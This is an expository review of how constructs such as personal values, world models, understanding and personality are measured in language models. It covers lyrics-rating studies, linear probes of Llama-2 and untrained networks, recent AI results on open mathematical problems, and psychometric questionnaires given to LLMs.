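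They also checked the ratings against Schwartz's model, which arranges the values in a circle with compatible values next to each other. On a map of the lyrics ratings, the values were near most of their expected neighbours, much as in a cross-cultural study of people's own values. The similarity is encouraging, though they compared the maps by eye. The pattern may also partly reflect the raters' general beliefs about which values go together, because each rater scored all ten.

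Automatic scoring was less convincing. The best method, which compared the lyrics with a validated dictionary of value words, produced a rank correlation above .10 with the human ordering for 76% of songs. That threshold is low, since two random orderings of ten values would correlate above .10 more than a third of the time. Simple word counts passed it for 47.8% of songs, not far above chance. Demetriou and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

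The follow-up, *Towards Automatic Personal Value Estimation in Song Lyrics with Large Language Models*, used three small language models to score the values in the lyrics of 400 songs. For individual values, the models' scores correlated moderately to strongly with the average human ratings. But the map of the models' scores put values in the wrong places relative to one another, while the human map again mostly matched the theory. The models also gave a score for every value, whereas people often answered that an excerpt did not show one. A developer who checked only the correlation with the human ratings would have missed both problems.

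An independent study, *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (Smith, Ho and Laux, 2026), has since tested whether language models label lyrics the same way when asked again, and whether they agree with each other. It used five models available in spring 2025 to label lyrics for self-esteem, self-control, seeking belonging and seeking recognition. Corrected for chance, the models' agreement with their own earlier answers about self-esteem was .72 to .83, but their agreement with each other was only .61. For seeking recognition, the figures were .47 to .68 for self-agreement and .42 between models. Smith and colleagues then trained a classifier on labels that a model had given consistently, and tested it on 1,572 songs with human-validated labels. Of the songs the classifier marked as seeking recognition, only 21% had that human-validated label, compared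 with 14% of all the songs in the test.

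## Claims that language models show general intelligence

The hiring and music studies examined the scores that a system produces, while the 2024 paper by Altmeyer and colleagues is about measurements that researchers take inside a language model. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that correlations between a model's internal numbers and facts about the world are no evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some researchers had found such correlations and presented them as a sign that the model had learned how the world is laid out. AGI has no agreed definition, but it loosely means a system that can handle many kinds of task, including new ones.

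According to the contribution statement, all four authors developed the idea. Patrick Altmeyer wrote the software, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft with Demetriou and Antony Bartlett. Liem supervised the work and contributed to the method, literature review and editing. The main text is about hypothesis tests and definitions rather than construct validity, so the link to Liem's earlier work is an interpretation. But the problem is similar, in that people take a score that correlates with something measurable and treat it as a measure of a construct such as "understanding".

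### Reading a map from Llama-2

The paper's main target was Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran 39,585 place names through each model. Every layer of the model turns a name into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Gurnee and Tegmark then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts a place's latitude or longitude. With the activations in a matrix Z and the true coordinates in Y, the weights are

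W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

The probe is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit noise. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen. For locations within New York City, the figure was only 36%.

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence that language models learn "literal world models". The paper went viral on X, and in a later revision they claimed only that the models learn the basic ingredients of a world model. They did not claim that Llama-2 was generally intelligent, so their paper is a better example of overinterpreting probe results than of an AGI claim.

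### A map from an untrained network

Altmeyer and colleagues tried to get a similar map from a network that had learned nothing. They took 4,217 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, all in countries near the top of the world football rankings. Each place had ten input features, including its coordinates mixed half and half with random noise. They added 490 columns of purely random numbers and passed everything through a layer of 400 artificial neurons with random weights. Then they fitted a linear probe on 3,374 of the places and predicted the coordinates of the other 843. The predictions formed a rough but recognisable world map. (The paper misprints the ridge formula in a way that nobody could compute, because it inverts a matrix that isn't square.)

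The comparison with Llama-2 is weaker than it looks, because the random layer's inputs already contained the answer. Doubling a noisy coordinate gives the true one plus an error that is usually under five degrees, which is small on a world map. The random layer only had to preserve this information. Llama-2 received names such as "Los Angeles", which don't contain coordinates. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that its training text probably contained them, since it included Wikipedia. That explains where the information came from, but the model still had to learn to connect the coordinates with the names.

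A closer control would be an untrained copy of the same model given the same inputs, but Gurnee and Tegmark do not report one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, made this comparison for a model trained only on taxi routes through Manhattan. A probe for the coordinates of intersections reached an R² of .988 in the trained network and about .5 in an untrained one. So a probe can look fairly successful on an untrained network, as Altmeyer and colleagues warned, but training made a large difference.

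Gurnee and Tegmark did test another alternative explanation, that Llama-2 stores only the country of each place. The probe could then still score well by giving each place the average coordinates of its country. To check this, they refitted the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of all predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so guessing would give .5. For the largest model, this error rose from .071 to .164 when the place's country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

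### Inflation and birds

For their other main experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had tuned on statements from the US central bank. It sorts sentences into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates to control inflation), "dovish" (favouring low rates) and neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues reduced the model's activations for each sentence to 128 numbers and fitted probes to predict inflation and government bond yields. They fitted the probes on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. The probes did about as well as a simple baseline that forecasts each indicator from its own past values.

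To challenge the possible reading that this shows the model understands the economy, the team wrote sentences about birds, changing "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" to "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". The test used ten sentences in each of four groups: rising prices, falling prices, growing numbers of hawks and shrinking numbers of doves. The probe's median inflation forecast was higher for rising prices than for random noise, and lower for falling prices. The same happened with hawks and doves, though the effect was somewhat smaller.

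This can be read as a failure of discriminant validity, since a measure of what central bankers say about inflation shouldn't respond to the number of hawks. But the test's design made that result more likely. The bird sentences share phrases such as "all-time highs" and "back to target" with the real ones, and "hawk" and "dove" are close to the labels the model had learned to assign. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote half of the sentences themselves and picked the rest by hand from ChatGPT's suggestions, which they had first sorted by the probe's predictions. They acknowledge that ten sentences per group are too few to establish statistical significance.

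The comparison with noise is also easy to fail. For a linear probe, the average prediction for random noise centred on zero is the probe's constant term, and almost any sentence will score above or below that. The probe was also trained only on central bank sentences, so its training didn't teach it to ignore birds. The model's activations may distinguish birds from prices in ways that the probe doesn't use, in which case the fault lies in the probe.

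In a third, simpler example, principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, recovers the level and slope of bond yields, but nobody claims that it understands economics.

These experiments show that a successful probe is not enough evidence of understanding, but they do not show that large language models lack understanding. A result supports a hypothesis when it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. A probe that performs clearly better on the model than on an untrained copy, and that works for countries it was not trained on, is therefore still some evidence of understanding.

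### Whether models use what a probe finds

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers can check this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. When Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron at different values, Llama-2 changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book each came out.

Later experiments changed whole patterns of activations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses one by Chen and colleagues. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from those that matched the city's true coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language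 Models* (2025), researchers altered activations to make a model say that one object was above another, succeeding in all 100 cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that such changes affect answers, but describes the underlying representations as "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated" into the model's decisions.

The most detailed evidence comes from the taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues shifted its internal position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final move in at least one trial. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Setting this signal to north made the taxi drive north, and removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

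Other researchers had concluded from the same model's illegal turns that it had no coherent map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside it and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's current position. Strengthening that signal prevented many of the errors. Failed tests can therefore mislead researchers, as successful probes can. These findings reveal little about general intelligence because the model handles only taxi routes, but they show that researchers can now test claims about internal maps much more strictly than in 2023.

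### Human bias and proposed remedies

Altmeyer and colleagues also suggest that people find claims of machine intelligence so convincing partly because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. According to a psychological theory they cite, people do this because they readily use what they know about themselves to explain other things, because they want company, and because they want to feel competent in dealing with the things around them. The desire to feel competent may affect AI experts especially, because their careers depend on showing that they understand an opaque technology.

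Their other answer is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A researcher may ask whether a result fits the idea that a model is intelligent, without asking how likely the same result would be if the model were not intelligent. The risk is real, but Altmeyer and colleagues have no evidence that it influenced Gurnee and Tegmark. Sceptics face the same risk, for example when they choose test sentences using the probe they want to discredit.

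They recommend that researchers openly discuss the risk of human bias when interpreting results, and draw no conclusions about AGI without strong hypothesis tests that place the burden of proof on those claiming it. They also want the field to define "intelligence" and "AGI" more precisely and agree publicly on how to measure them, in a way that allows for outside auditors. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, build on the paper but doubt that one definition can work, because competing definitions reflect different values. They want researchers to replace the goal of AGI with multiple, more specific goals.

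Altmeyer and colleagues also want to change how science gives credit, an idea they take from Liem and Demetriou's *Treat societally impactful scientific insights as open-source software artifacts* (2023). Programmers usually keep a main version of their software, develop changes in separate branches and merge them after review. In Liem and Demetriou's proposal, the main branch would hold the current scientific consensus, and a paper would be a numbered release that others can cite while work continues. Reviewers would check small pieces as they appear, and a public history would show who contributed what. Researchers could then correct errors as routinely as programmers fix bugs, without the stigma of a retraction.

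The 2024 paper follows part of this plan. It has a contribution statement, and Altmeyer, Liem and colleagues (2025), in *Software and data underlying the publication*, archived the code, results and test sentences, so anyone can repeat the bird test. The full proposal would make errors like the misprinted formula easy to fix. Deciding what belongs in the main branch would be harder, because programmers can often run a test that passes or fails, but no such test exists for whether a probe result shows understanding.

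### What recent mathematical results change

In 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that a model's most impressive results came from memorised training data. Results on open mathematical problems are far stronger evidence of capability, because nobody had published the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

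In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, after giving its model about 4,000 to try. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. A complete computer-checked proof accompanies 42% of them. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most required a general argument.

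The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in two of the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls them "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart. The 2024 paper by Altmeyer and colleagues contrasted AGI with an algorithm that merely integrates qualities of its training data, a choice of hypotheses that now looks dated. A model that applies Sauer's technique to a new problem may be integrating qualities of its training data, as human mathematicians do with the papers they read, but it still proves a new theorem.

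The paper's objection to AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for solving geometry problems, also does not apply to these results, which cover hundreds of open problems across mathematics. Altmeyer and colleagues dismissed AlphaGeometry because logic programs from the 1950s could already prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry.

The doubts about probing remain, because a correct proof doesn't reveal how the model represented the problem. The demand for definitions also remains. Anyone with the skill can check a proof, so the claim that a model can solve open problems is about what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. General intelligence is still a construct, and how far mathematical results support the claim that a model has it depends on what the term covers.

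### Giving language models human tests

Another way to argue that a model is intelligent, or has a personality, is to give it a test designed for people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

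Their main technical objection concerns measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. Psychologists often model the answer to question i as

answerᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

where αᵢ is a constant and λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If a test is invariant, people with the same level of extraversion should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists estimated αᵢ and λᵢ from human answers. If the values differ for language models, a model and a person with the same score may not have the same level of the trait, and the model may not have the trait at all.

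It also means little if a model's personality scores resemble the human average. On one Big Five questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Random answers average about 3. So does giving the same answer to every question, because half of the items are scored in reverse.

Checking that a new intelligence test agrees with older ones doesn't solve the problem either. Sühr and colleagues note that models might do well on all the tests simply because developers trained them with more computing power. They accept benchmarks as useful for ranking models, and object only to treating the scores as measures of human traits.

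In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and ran the usual psychometric checks on the results. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the questions. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed many answers. One model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

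The tests correlated with one another much as they do in humans. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of .47. The other two predicted correlations, .43 and −.37, also had the expected sign. This looks like weak evidence of convergent validity. With 17 models, none of the three correlations would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and several models belong to the same families, so they are not independent.

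Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The test scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with this behaviour. Models that appeared less sexist on the questionnaire tended to write letters with more gender stereotypes. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This could also explain why the sexism and racism scores correlate, since both may partly measure how cautiously a model answers sensitive questions.

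The behavioural measures need validation too. Jung and colleagues measured sexism in the letters by counting stereotypical words, and used only one task for each construct. Their results also don't rule out that some human tests work for some models. They cite Serapio-García and colleagues, who found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Serapio-García and colleagues created a sample of "people" by telling each model to play many characters, so the result may depend on which characters they chose.
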